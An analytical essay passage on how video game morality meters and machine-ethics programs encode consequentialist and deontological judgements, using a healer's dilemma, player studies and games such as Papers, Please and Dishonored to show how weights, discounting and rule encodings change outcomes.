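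A moral meter gives the healer's choice a strange score. Suppose that treating a patient adds 1 point and that stealing or breaking a promise subtracts 5.

| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **A**: treat Ana | +1 | 1 |
| **B**: treat the five strangers, break the promise | +5 − 5 | 0 |
| **C**: steal more doses, successfully | +6 − 5 | 1 |
| **C**: try to steal and get arrested | −5, or −10 if leaving Ana untreated breaks the promise | −5 or −10 |

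Saving five people (B) scores lower than saving one (A). If the designer reduced the penalty for a broken promise from 5 to anything under 4, B would score higher than A. The order would also reverse if the designer kept the penalty at 5 but subtracted 1 for every patient who died, because A would fall to −4 and B to −1. Option C can score 1 or −10 for the same decision, depending on the guards. The ethical theory is in the weights and the list of weighted events, and players usually see neither.

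*Alter Ego*, a text-based life simulator that Activision published in the 1980s, tried to record motives. It asked players to choose an attitude along with each action, and doing something "mischievously" could have different results from doing it "maliciously". Heron and Belford know of no later game that attempted quite the same thing, and they doubt that most games could stop for such questions without becoming tedious. A program with this system could distinguish between the two healers who treat Ana for different reasons, but only if they reported their motives truthfully, and a player who knows that the kinder motive earns a better result has a reason to lie.

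### How players respond to meters

Most players choose to be good, at least the first time. In player data from *Mass Effect 3*, 64.5% were Paragons and 35.5% were Renegades. GamesRadar's *Study suggests that players aren't being evil enough* describes a survey of 1,000 players by a researcher named Lange. Among those who play a game only once, about 60% said they played as entirely good, 5% as entirely evil, and close to 35% decided case by case. Those who play a game twice gave similar answers for their first playthrough, but about half turned to evil on the second.

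These figures don't show whether a meter affected anyone, since commercial games rarely come in versions with and without one. The Macquarie researchers built *The Great Fire* so that they could change the meter without changing the rest of the game, which takes about half an hour to play. The player is Frankie, an usher at a cinema in a 1940s Australian country town, who has to deal with a vengeful psychopath called Harry. The scored choices include stealing a sleeping man's money, kicking a harmless dog, calling a coin toss, and shooting Harry after his capture. The game also has two versions of the trolley problem. In one, Frankie can pull a lever that sacrifices one child to save three. In the other, Frankie can save three strangers by kicking away a chair and hanging the cinema's owner, Mr Feros.

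The researchers made two opposite meters. The "intuitive" one gave 15 Good points for whichever option most people find immediately compelling, and the "counter-intuitive" one gave 15 Evil points for the same option. For the coin toss, they simply declared heads good. For the trolley problems, they relied on earlier psychological studies to count pulling the lever as good and hanging Mr Feros as evil. Even the intuitive meter therefore follows no single theory, since it rewards a consequentialist verdict in one scene and a deontological verdict in another.

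Formosa and colleagues interviewed 25 students after they had played, 12 with the intuitive meter and 13 with the counter-intuitive one. There were 13 focus groups, though six of these had only one person in them. The researchers sorted what players said about the meter into four themes:

| Attitude to the meter | Share of coded passages |
|---|---|
| Treating it as a score | 31.7% |
| Ignoring it | 24.3% |
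| Rejecting it | 22.8% |
| Using it as a moral guide | 21.3% |

The percentages are shares of passages rather than players, and one player could express several attitudes. One player with a score of 75 Good was drawn to sparing Mr Feros because it would raise the score to 90. Another saw the hanging labelled evil, took the label for Kant's view, and said, "I'm a Consequentialist, so I'm going to ignore that." The two groups rejected the meter about equally often, but players with the intuitive meter were more likely to treat it as a guide and less likely to treat it as a score.

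Players also explained their choices in the interviews. Moral reasons made up 39.3% of the coded passages and emotional ones 24.1%. The moral passages were mostly general statements that something was wrong (11.5% of all passages) or consequentialist reasons such as saving more lives (9.5%). Specifically deontological reasons accounted for 2.6%, and concern for one's own moral character for 1.7%. Trolley problems prompt people to count lives, so different choices could have produced a different mix of reasons.

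*The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games* (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2023) measured the meter's effect on choices by comparing three versions of it with a version of the game that had no meter. Players generally ignored the meter when the right answer was obvious, but it could influence them when the choice was ambiguous, and more so if it seemed trustworthy. About 10% of players will steal regardless of the meter, according to *Good vs evil* (Thwaites, 2023), an account of the research for the university. According to Kotaku Australia, Malcolm Ryan, who led the work, has said that a meter could shift players' choices in a trolley problem from an even split to about 70/30. He also said that changes to the meter affected even players who said they had ignored it, an effect that interviews alone would not have revealed.

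Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023), in *The Great Fire*, a summary of the project, add that players took the meter's advice on ambiguous choices as long as it had agreed with their intuitions earlier in the game. This is slightly worrying, because players come to trust a meter when it marks obvious wrongs like kicking a dog as evil. It then influences them most on choices like the hanging of Mr Feros, where the designer knows the right answer no better than they do. Other players' choices can have the same effect. Sansare (2021), in *The Impact of Social Proof on Moral Decision-Making in Video Games*, showed players invented statistics about what others had chosen, and in preliminary results they tended to follow the majority when the moral choice was ambiguous.

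The way a game presents a dilemma can also change players' answers, even without a score. *Ashes or Breath* (2025), which describes a mixed-reality dilemma game, cites experiments in which people gave more utilitarian responses when they acted out classic dilemmas in virtual reality. The victims in all of these games are fictional, but *The Morality Game* (2026) presents an online platform on which researchers can match participants with bots or with real people who value the payoffs at stake. Participants also see how likely they are to meet the same partner again, so researchers could check whether people are kind only when they expect kindness in return.

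### Papers, Please

Lucas Pope's *Papers, Please* (2013) raises moral questions throughout but has no moral meter. The player is a border inspector in Arstotzka, a fictional police state in the 1980s, and checks travellers' documents against rules that change every day. The player decides almost nothing except whether to admit, refuse or, later in the game, detain the person at the window.

The inspector earns $5 for each traveller processed correctly. The first two mistakes lose only that pay, but later ones also bring fines, which rise by $5 for every two further mistakes. Each night the inspector pays $20 for rent, $20 for food and $10 for heating, so covering a full day's costs takes ten correct decisions. The family can safely go without food one night and heating the next, which lowers the average nightly cost to $35, or seven correct decisions. Longer periods of cold or hunger make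 them ill and eventually kill them. An inspector who doesn't pay the rent goes to prison, and the game ends.

Under these rules, the inspector loses money by showing mercy. Suppose a woman without an entry permit begs to join her husband. Refusing her earns $5, and admitting her earns nothing. If the third and fourth mistakes bring fines of $5 each and the fifth and sixth bring $10 each, six acts of mercy cost $30 in lost pay and $30 in fines, a total of $60, which is more than the family spends in a day. The fine is the same whether the inspector took pity on someone or overlooked a wrong date. The number on the screen is the inspector's money, and the game doesn't label it as a measure of goodness.

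Later in the game, the inspector can also make money by taking bribes from travellers, earning bonuses for detaining people, and accepting large payments from EZIC, a revolutionary group whose requests begin with letting an agent through and go as far as murder. EZIC will eventually try to kill an inspector who doesn't cooperate, and the state will execute one who is disloyal.

Formosa, Ryan and Staines find four moral themes in the game:

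- **Dehumanisation.** Time pressure teaches the player to look at the documents and stop listening to the people. Pope told them he wanted to show how even good people can become "uncaring cogs".
- **Privacy.** After a terrorist attack the inspector gets an X-ray scanner for finding weapons. It also shows travellers naked, and the player soon has to use it on people whose faces don't seem to match the sex in their passports.
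- **Fairness.** The inspector can't afford to help everyone, and nobody can check whose story is true. Even a modest rule, such as admitting anyone who is rejoining a spouse, may cost too much to apply every time among three or four hundred travellers.
- **Loyalty.** The player drifts into serving the state or the revolutionaries through a series of small favours, without ever making one big decision.

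A consequentialist could play the game by weighing a traveller's need against a cold night for the family, and a deontologist could refuse to use the scanner and accept the fine. The rules set the penalties but don't determine which player is right.

It is unclear how many players think about the game in this way. Formosa, Ryan and Staines base their analysis on an imagined "reflective" player, with support from Pope and from comments in reviews and forums. They also quote Joel Yliluoma, who held a record for finishing the game fastest and chose whom to admit purely by how many people he could process in a day, turning some away because "they talk too much". In the essay *The System Cannot Stop Us Caring* (Mechanics of Magic, June 2026), a player describes pausing over every traveller's story at first, and later no longer seeing the people in the queue as people. The game worked roughly as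 Pope intended for that player, who noticed the change, but a player who doesn't notice it may just enjoy a game about checking paperwork.

### Scripted and systemic choices

*Papers, Please* is mainly *systemic*, meaning that its dilemmas arise from the ordinary rules of play. In a *scripted* game, writers set up each dilemma and usually offer two to four answers. Because every answer needs its own scenes, the branches tend to rejoin before the next episode. Formosa, Ryan and Staines see moral meters as an awkward bridge between the two kinds of design. A meter turns a scripted event, such as blowing up a city, into a number that the system can store, then turns that number back into a label for the script, losing most of the detail.

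Ryan, Staines and Formosa's paper on the four lenses offers a way to compare the two approaches by looking at how a game engages each of four parts of moral skill. The four parts come from a model in moral psychology.

| Lens | Question for the designer | A scripted example | In *Papers, Please* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Focus** | Why would the player treat this as a moral choice? | In *The Walking Dead*, an orphaned girl learns from the player's example | The player has a family to support and a job that leaves little time for conscience |
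| **Sensitivity** | Does the player have to notice the moral issue? | In *Mass Effect 2*, a coloured icon signals a Paragon or Renegade act | Nothing marks the use of a stamp or scanner as a moral act |
| **Judgement** | Is it hard to decide what is right? | In *Fallout 3*, a sentient tree asks to die, but a community depends on it | Family, travellers and the state compete for the same few seconds |
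| **Action** | Is it hard to carry out the decision? | The player picks a line of dialogue and the rest follows | The player must earn enough to afford mercy, and can miss a wanted criminal by accident |

The *Mass Effect 2* icons show how a test of moral sensitivity can go wrong. They test reflexes more than moral perception, because the player has a few seconds to press a button and knows whether the act will be Paragon or Renegade but not what it is.

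Nobody has a good general simulation of social life, so systemic games mostly model physical and economic matters, and their characters tend to be flat. This suits the theme of *Papers, Please*, because an overworked inspector sees people as paperwork, but in most games it is a weakness. In *Industry Perspective on Systems-Driven Moral Game Design* (Sansare, 2025), game developers explained why studios prefer scripts even though many academics favour systems. They said that systems are unpredictable and that players may focus on playing efficiently and miss the moral point. They also criticised scripts, which can leave players choosing between two options when neither matches their values. Sansare suggests combining systemic play with scripted support. *Papers, Please* already does some of this. Scripted characters interrupt the routine when the player has stopped listening, such as a man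 who needs surgery he can't get at home or a woman who fears that her pimp is behind her in the queue.

### Sicart's criticism and the case for meters

The game scholar Miguel Sicart objects to scored morality because it replaces the player's own moral thinking. He distinguishes between a *reactive* player, who looks for the best strategy, and a *reflective* one, who also considers what that strategy means. He argues that if a closed system has already evaluated every choice, players are "deprived of their ethical capacities" and only have to learn what the system rewards. He prefers games in which many small choices add up and the player has to work out their moral meaning. He also thinks conflict between a game's rules and its story can be useful, because it can make players question the rules. This conflict is common in *Papers, Please*, where the rules reward the inspector for turning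 away people the player is meant to pity.

In the four-lenses paper, Ryan and colleagues similarly advised designers to avoid meters if they want players to make moral decisions for moral reasons. The same group's later interviews suggest that this advice is too strong. Some players did chase points, but others said the label reminded them to stop and think, or made them consider the other side before choosing. Schrier, whose work Formosa and colleagues discuss, defends meters as feedback because even a crude one shows players the game's values, and they can then think about how their choices affect its world. Neely, in *The Ethics of Choice in Single-Player Video Games*, argues that games with seemingly superficial meters can still be attempts to promote moral reflection.

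A meter can also support role-play. Someone playing a fallen Jedi wants the game to reflect the fall, and needn't agree with its morality any more than an actor agrees with Macbeth's. *Moral calculus in videogames* suggests that designers could also use a meter to show the consequences of a theory. A game could score players strictly by one theory's standards and let them discover that a high score sometimes requires an act they find repellent. That would be a much better use of a meter than most games have made, but the designer would have to choose a theory and apply it consistently, which even the intuitive meter in *The Great Fire* does not do.

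Feedback can also come without a number. In *Knights of the Old Republic II*, companions comment on the player's actions and gradually become more like the player, so a cruel player may watch a favourite character become cruel. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a role-playing study in which participants kept a diary of their play, and writing it led them to reconsider choices they had first made for purely tactical reasons. A diary can record a player's reasons, which no meter can, but it depends on the player's honesty, as *Alter Ego* did.

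## Scoring outcomes

A strictly consequentialist program needs a forecast of what each action would lead to and a way to turn the forecasts into numbers. It makes little use of the player's reasons. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a very small program that applies Bentham's version of utilitarianism. For each possible action, the user names the people affected and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel, and how likely that is. JEREMY converts the pleasure estimate to a number from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

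Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine can follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it does the arithmetic strictly and can consider every action without favouring anyone. But the result depends on the quality of the input. Suppose the healer enters 2 for each patient who would live and −2 for each who would die. The healer has to enter both a certainty and a 0.8 chance as "very likely", which counts as 0.8. Option B (treat the five strangers) scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4, and option C (steal more doses) scores 6 × 1.6 = 9.6. JEREMY recommends the theft because its three levels of likelihood can't distinguish B's certain outcome from C's risky one.

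### Whose welfare, and in what units

A designer must first list whose welfare counts. Classic utilitarians included everyone an act affects. The table for the healer's choice does not meet that standard because it leaves out the guards, the owner of the stolen doses and anyone who falls ill next month.

Programs also group people together to save computation. In the framework of *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), a program must give the same treatment to everyone it merges into one unit. If the healer's program stored all six people as "patients", it could not represent treating only Ana or only the strangers. Its only way to save anyone would be to treat everyone, so it would choose the theft without comparing it with A or B.

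The next decision is what to measure. So far the healer's program has counted survivors, but it could count years of life instead. Suppose Ana would live another 60 years and the strangers another 5 each. Then A scores 60, B scores 25, and C scores 0.8 × 85 = 68. The program now chooses C, and B drops from first place to last.

Pleasure and preferences are harder to count than years. We can find out what Jones prefers by asking what Jones would choose, but not whether that preference is stronger than Smith's, and philosophers still disagree about how to compare the two. A game designer makes them comparable by giving both characters a happiness bar that runs from 0 to 100. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) observes that computer scientists use "utility" as a proxy for a person's good, and the sum of utilities as a proxy for the good of society, often without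 considering alternatives.

A happiness bar can leave out whether the things that make people happy are real. Robert Nozick's experience machine, for example, gives people the pleasant illusion of friends and achievements but none of the real things. It doesn't seem irrational to refuse to be connected to it, but a program that maximises the bar would connect everyone.

*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that a reinforcement learning agent is like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. The comparison holds only if the reward measures everyone's welfare. An agent that maximises only its own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is an egoist. Tennant and colleagues had to reward it with the sum of both players' payoffs to make it utilitarian.

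### The sum and the worst off

Once the program has a number for each person in each outcome, it can compute the expected sum for an action a:

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × [ u₁(o) + u₂(o) + … + uₙ(o) ]

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and uᵢ(o) is person i's welfare in that outcome. If uᵢ(o) is 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, V is the expected number of survivors, which is 1 for A, 5 for B and 4.8 for C. The program picks B. It would pick C if the chance of avoiding the guards were above 5/6, or about 0.83, which a healer could hardly distinguish from 0.8.

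A designer who cares most about the worst-off person can replace the sum with a minimum:

W(a) = minᵢ Σₒ P(o | a) × uᵢ(o)

This program calculates each person's expected welfare, which here is their chance of survival, and scores each action by the lowest value. Under A the strangers have no chance, and under B Ana has none, so both score 0. Under C everyone has a 0.8 chance, so the program picks C. Both programs score actions only by their outcomes, but one chooses to steal and the other doesn't.

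*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers an agent that maximises the minimum in this way, following the philosopher John Rawls, and worries that helping only the least contented may not be politically realistic. It suggests a compromise, which is to pass each person's number through a function that rises more and more slowly, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The square root has this shape:

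| Option | Sum of chances | Lowest chance | Sum of square roots of chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: treat Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B**: treat the five strangers | **5** | 0 | 5 |
| **C**: steal more doses | 4.8 | **0.8** | 6 × √0.8 ≈ **5.37** |

The order of the steps matters too. If the program takes square roots of the results instead of the chances, the square roots have no effect, because everyone ends up with 0 or 1 and each is its own square root. B wins again, by 5 to 4.8.

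The minimum also depends on whether the program averages before or after finding the worst-off person. If theft is impossible and the healer tosses a coin between A and B, everyone has a 0.5 chance of surviving. W therefore ranks the coin toss above B, although the expected number of survivors falls from 5 to 3. If the program instead finds the worst-off person in each outcome and then averages, the coin toss scores 0, because somebody dies whichever way the coin lands.

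Scoring by average happiness has a different flaw, because the average can rise when an unhappy person dies. If three villagers have happiness scores of 8, 8 and 2, the total is 18 and the average is 6. When the unhappy one dies, the total falls to 16 but the average rises to 8. Defenders of average utilitarianism reply that killing the worst off would put everyone else in danger, since someone else would then be the worst off. In a program that doesn't model fear, this danger wouldn't lower the survivors' scores.

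### Later people and short horizons

Most actions have effects that go on for some time, so the program also has to add up welfare over time. Kanwal and colleagues use the same discounted sum as reinforcement learning, with total welfare in place of reward:

M = U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …

U(sₜ) is everyone's welfare at time t. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per year, a life saved in ten years counts as 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of a life saved today. The program would save five people now over fourteen in ten years (14 × 0.35 ≈ 4.9).

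Discounting future benefits departs from classic utilitarianism, which gave equal weight to similar benefits whoever received them. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) compares discounting future lives with discounting the lives of people who are far away, and doubts that there is any good moral reason for it. The paper accepts that discounting is hard to avoid in practice, because effects far in the future are hard to predict.

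Programmers usually discount future rewards for other reasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and makes the agent's estimates of value converge on a single answer. Economists treat the discount factor as a fact about someone's preferences, but in reinforcement learning it is often a setting that the user tunes. An agent may therefore give little weight to later people because its programmer wanted training to converge.

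One legitimate reason to discount future benefits is that the town may not survive to receive them. If there is a 1% chance each year that a disaster destroys the town, the chance that it still exists in 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) argues that such risks are separate from a preference for earlier benefits and belong in the forecast of what a project will yield. Discounting for either reason can produce the same numbers, but the probability of disaster is a claim about the world, so a designer can correct it if the town builds a flood wall.

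A program can also ignore later effects by not looking far enough ahead. Kanwal and colleagues give an example with five users of a social network: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector". A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at first but cause resentment that fades slowly. These are the scores, where numbers closer to 0 are better:

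| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

A program that looks two steps ahead picks the wrong action, even though its measure of welfare and its model of the users are both correct.

A program with limited computation can look further ahead only if it tracks fewer people and relationships. Suppose storing each person or relationship takes one unit of computation, and following it through each step takes another. With 120 units, the program can follow 10 items for 11 steps, 20 for 5, or 40 for 2. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that people who share values may still disagree because some consider more people and others look further ahead.

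### Chaos in Dishonored

*Dishonored*, a stealth game that Arkane Studios released in 2012, gives the player results to think about. The player is Corvo Attano, a bodyguard falsely accused of murdering an empress, who hunts the conspirators through the plague-ridden city of Dunwall. Corvo can kill them or find another way to remove them. The game keeps a hidden total called chaos and shows the player only a high or low rating after each mission. PC Gamer's *Bethesda reveals raw details on Dishonored Chaos and stealth detection mechanics* gives the publisher's basic rule, which is that killing less than 20% of the characters in a mission should keep the rating low. The fan-run Dishonored Wiki lists the numbers behind it:

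| Event | Change in chaos |
|---|---|
| Killing a civilian, or most assassination targets | +6 |
| Killing four or five guards, depending on the group | +6 |
| Five alarms, or five bodies that someone discovers | +6 |
| Killing rats or wolfhounds | 0 |
| Removing an assassination target without killing | −20 |

Each mission has its own threshold for high chaos, past which the city has more guards, rats and "weepers", plague victims who attack on sight. The late empress's daughter, Emily, takes after Corvo, and in high chaos she draws pictures of him with a bloody sword. If the chaos total is at least 390 before the final mission, Samuel, the boatman who has helped Corvo, fires a shot to warn the guards that Corvo is coming. If the total is below 168, the final mission takes place under clear skies.

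Raphael Colantonio, one of the directors of *Dishonored*, told Engadget in *Dishonored's chaos, morality and potentially over-powered hero* (2012) that the team avoided the labels "good" and "bad" because it didn't want to judge how people played. The system was meant to log how many people the player killed, and the endings would reflect that number. In *Dark Play in Dishonored* (2015), Jørgensen finds a strong consequentialist element in this system, since the game warns players early on that killing leads to more rats, more weepers and a darker ending. A consequentialist player who knows these rules therefore has good reason not to kill.

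The total is a poor measure of results, though. It doesn't include suffering. The player can remove the corrupt Pendleton brothers, who own slave mines, without killing them, but learns only afterwards that their tongues were cut out and they were sent to work in their own mines. The player can also hand Lady Boyle, another target, to an admirer who wants to keep her locked up. Jørgensen points out that a consequentialist might think death better than such a fate, but the game takes 20 points off the total for sparing a target this way. By the wiki's figures, a player who spares one target and murders three civilians lowers the total by 2.

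Jones (2012), in *Morality in Dishonored*, objects to the treatment of weepers. They are in agony, and the game offers no cure, so Jones killed them out of mercy while sparing almost everyone else. The game still counted each killing, and Jones couldn't see how ending their pain would spread panic. A designer could answer that a killing is a bad result in itself, separate from the death it causes. Some consequentialists count killings this way, and some philosophers think any moral theory could be rewritten in a similar way as a theory about results. But the game would then be scoring killing as such, and the plague would be only an illustration of the score, not the reason for it.

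In GameRevolution's *Dishonored 2’s Harvey Smith Believes Dishonored TV Series Would Be “Cool”*, Harvey Smith, Arkane's co-creative director, calls killing a person "inherently a negative act" and also says that not killing leads to a more stable society. The six points per civilian killed could represent either the wrongness of the act or its effect on society. The game can't provide evidence that not killing makes society more stable, because its designers wrote the rule that makes this true in the game.

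*Dishonored 2* scores killings somewhat more by their results than the first game did. In the first game, players used the Heart, a device that reveals characters' secrets, to decide whom to kill, although according to Game Developer the victim's identity made no difference to chaos. The wiki's figures do separate civilians from guards, so this presumably refers to individuals within a group. In the sequel, characters are sympathetic, guilty or murderous. Smith explained in PC Gamer's *Harvey Smith talks chaos, open worlds, and the differences between Dishonored 2* that killing a woman who murders elderly tenants for their retirement money adds fewer points, because her death "destabilises the world less", but it still adds to the total. If only results mattered, her death could lower the total, since her neighbours would be safer.

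The thresholds further weaken the link to results. One more death usually changes very little, but a death that crosses a threshold can change the whole city. In PC Gamer's *Saying one last goodbye to Dishonored*, a player who has been merciful for most of the game kills everyone guarding a pub near the end, knowing the total is too low to change the ending.

### Actual and expected results

*Dishonored* scores players on what actually happens. If Corvo knocks out a guard and leaves him in an alley where rats eat him, the game counts a kill, as it does if the guard drowns in a puddle or is hit by another enemy's grenade. The death by rats counts even if the player had never seen rats do this and so could not have foreseen it.

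The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example about rotten meat to distinguish foreseen, foreseeable and likely harm. Bob feeds the meat to his children because he isn't paying attention. Carol notices the rot but feeds it to them anyway because she doesn't want to buy more. Their son Don feeds it to his little sister without knowing that rotten meat makes people sick. If an act is wrong only when the agent foresaw the harm, only Carol acted wrongly. If it is enough that the agent could have foreseen the harm, Bob also acted wrongly. Don acted wrongly only if the standard is what was likely to happen, even if he could not have foreseen it.

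A game could use expected results instead. If rats reach the alley three times in ten, leaving a guard there could count as 0.3 of a death every time, whether or not the rats come. The designer can find that probability by running the scene repeatedly, but the player can't. Under this standard of likelihood, Don would be to blame. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) offers a less strict standard, on which an agent has to choose what it can *rationally believe* will produce the most utility. To apply it to a player, the game would have to track what the player has had a chance to learn.

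Reinforcement learning combines actual and expected results. Each time a simulated healer tries the theft, its reward is the actual number of survivors, either six or none. Over thousands of attempts the average reward settles near 4.8, so the healer learns to choose by expected results. But after only five attempts, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that the healer has never been arrested and still values the theft at 6.

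### A standard of rightness or a way of deciding

People often object that consequentialism is impossible to follow, since nobody can work out every effect of every act. The usual reply is that consequentialism can be the standard for whether an act is right without being the method people use to decide what to do. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through his calculation before every moral judgment.

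In reinforcement learning, the reward is the standard for judging an agent's actions, and the policy is a separate means of choosing them. A trained agent can hand out medicine without calculating anyone's welfare, and a consequentialist has no objection if the results are good. JEREMY, by contrast, chooses actions by applying the standard itself.

The reply therefore justifies shortcuts in a policy, such as a short horizon that works well enough, but not in a reward or a game's score, because the program has no further standard for correcting those. If the reward gives less weight to later people, an agent that neglects them is following its standard correctly.

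Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should recommend making decisions mostly by rules. Act consequentialists still judge each act by its own results, so they might advise the healer never to steal, then say that the healer acted wrongly by following this advice on a day when the guards were asleep. Rule consequentialists avoid this conflict by judging an act right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences.

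A program can represent the difference between act and rule consequentialism by what it simulates. Suppose a town has 100 healers, and each can save four more lives by breaking a promise. Patients still trust healers if a few break their promises, but if all of them do, sick people stay at home and 1,000 die. An act-consequentialist program tests one healer at a time while the others keep their word. Each test favors breaking the promise, so the program chooses that every time. A rule-consequentialist program simulates the whole town twice, once with every healer keeping promises and once with every healer breaking them. Breaking promises saves 400 more patients but leads to 1,000 deaths, so the program chooses to keep them.

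Bench-Capon's example of the ant and the grasshopper raises the same issue. The grasshopper has played all summer and will starve unless the ant gives up its feast. Giving looks right when judged as a single act, because food is a more basic need than feasting. Bench-Capon adds that giving would condone living off other people's work, so someone who asks which norms are best for the community has a reason to refuse.

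The standard objection to rule consequentialism is that it is "rule worship". If a healer could save four more lives by secretly breaking one promise, and everyone's trust would stay intact, it seems perverse for a theory that values good results to forbid breaking the promise. A programmer could add an exception for promises broken in secret, then another for the next such case. But if the program makes an exception whenever breaking the rule would do more good, it will choose the same acts as the program with no rules.

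## Rules, prohibitions and conflicting duties

Rule consequentialists keep a promise because a practice of keeping promises does the most good, whereas deontologists keep it because they owe it to someone. A programmer who wants to represent the deontologist's view has to decide whether a duty blocks the calculation of results, limits it, enters it as a penalty or comes before it. Any of these designs can produce a program that keeps the healer's promise to Ana, and they behave differently only when the stakes or the risks change. All of them take the list of duties as given, however the designer arrived at it, for instance by Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle.

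### Four ways to encode a duty

The simplest method is to remove forbidden actions before the program compares the rest. If the healer's program deletes every option that breaks a promise or involves theft, only A (treat Ana) remains, and the number of strangers makes no difference. Bench-Capon's deleted arrows work this way.

A programmer can instead let the agent break a rule, but only so often. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, give the standard form of this idea, which is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

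expected violations of rule i ≤ dᵢ, for every rule i

where dᵢ is the limit for that rule. If every limit is 0, the healer must choose A. Suppose the limit is 0 for thefts but 0.2 for broken promises. The program can't simply choose B (treat the five strangers), which breaks one promise for certain, but it can choose at random, treating Ana with probability 0.8 and the strangers with probability 0.2. This policy breaks 0.2 promises on average and saves 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 people instead of 1. The best permitted policy therefore breaks one promise in five on purpose. That might be fine for a limit on pollution, where only the total matters, but a healer who rolls dice and then abandons Ana has wronged her just as much as one who never rolled.

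The most common method is to subtract a penalty for each violation. With one point for each survivor, and penalties of 10 for a broken promise and 10 for a theft, the healer's options score as follows:

| Option | Expected survivors | Broken promise | Theft | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: treat Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| **B**: treat the five strangers | 5 | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| **C**: steal more doses | 4.8 | 0.2 × −10 = −2 | −10 | −7.2 |

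The program keeps the promise. But if the same five doses could save twelve strangers, B would score 12 − 10 = 2, and the program would break the promise.

A program that uses a lexicographic order never makes that trade, because it compares the options on the most important duty and considers the next one only to break a tie. If promises rank above theft, and theft above survivors, the program chooses A no matter how many strangers another option would save. Unlike deletion, a ranking also works when every option breaks a rule. Suppose the healer's five doses have gone bad, so that the only way to treat Ana is to steal, with the same 0.2 chance of arrest. Deletion leaves the healer no options. Under a ranking, the healer steals if promises come first and lets Ana down if theft does. The penalty program also lets her down, because stealing scores 0.8 − 10 − 2 = −11.2 and doing nothing scores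 −10.

### Absolute and threshold deontology

An absolute deontologist thinks some acts are wrong whatever is at stake. A *threshold* deontologist thinks a rule holds until the consequences of obeying it become terrible enough. For example, torturing one person might be wrong if it would save two people but permissible if it would save a thousand. Deleting forbidden actions, or ranking a duty above everything else, represents the absolute view. A penalty of 10 for breaking a promise looks like a threshold, since the agent will break the promise once doing so would save more than ten extra lives.

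The resemblance is imperfect because threshold deontologists usually reserve the exception for disasters, while enough of any benefit the program counts can outweigh a penalty. If curing a headache were worth 0.01 points, the program would abandon Ana to cure 1,101 headaches (11.01 − 10 = 1.01, against 1 for treating her). A designer who wants a real threshold has to specify which benefits can count against the duty.

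Critics of threshold deontology ask why a prohibition should give way when twelve lives are at stake but not when eleven are. A philosopher can reply that the threshold is vague, like the line between bald and not bald, but a programmer has to set it at a specific number.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), classes a system as deontological if its designers wrote down norms and then had the agent optimise a utility function. The healer's penalty program would qualify. The label fairly describes where the program's norms came from, but when there are twelve strangers, the program breaks the promise because doing so gives a higher total, which is a consequentialist reason.

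Games also contain both absolute and conditional rules. In *Dwarf Fortress*, a fantasy world simulation, the data files specify how each civilisation responds to types of act such as theft or oath-breaking. The response "unthinkable" corresponds to an absolute prohibition. Another response treats the act as justified for an extreme reason, which is a form of threshold deontology with no numerical threshold. By default, elves find it unthinkable to kill plants but acceptable to eat intelligent enemies, while dwarves find eating intelligent enemies unthinkable. Such differences can lead to war. The settings record what each society condemns without marking any society as right.

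In *Baldur's Gate 3*, a role-playing game from 2023, paladins get some of their powers from an oath. A paladin who violates it, for example by attacking a peaceful character without provocation, loses those powers. Unlike in games with a moral meter, earlier good deeds don't offset the violation. The player can then become an "Oathbreaker" with different powers or pay 1,000 gold to restore the oath. Although the oath is binding in the story, a player with enough gold can choose to break it and pay to have it restored.

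### What should an absolute rule say about a risk?

Option C carries a 0.2 chance of breaking the promise to Ana, but a rule against theft excludes it anyway. To look at the risk alone, suppose that a neighbouring town offers the healer five more doses for free. There is a 0.2 chance that bandits stop the healer on the road, in which case nobody gets treated. The journey saves 4.8 people on average without any theft, and the encodings disagree about it:

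| Encoding | Five strangers, no journey | Twelve strangers, no journey | Five strangers, journey possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove forbidden actions** | A | A | Depends on whether a risky act counts as forbidden |
| **Allow 0.2 broken promises** | A, but B one time in five | A, but B one time in five | Journey |
| **Subtract 10** | A | B | Journey (4.8 − 2 = 2.8) |
| **Rank promises first** | A | A | A |

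If an absolutist forbids any act that might break the promise, even treating Ana at once is forbidden, since the healer might drop the bottle. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) describe a self-driving car that never leaves the garage for the same reason. It ranks avoiding collisions above everything else, and every trip has some chance of a collision, while staying parked has none.

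The absolutist could instead forbid only risks above some level, such as 5%. The healer could then make twenty journeys, each with a 4% risk of breaking a promise, and would have a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of breaking at least one. The series looks reckless even though each journey is permissible.

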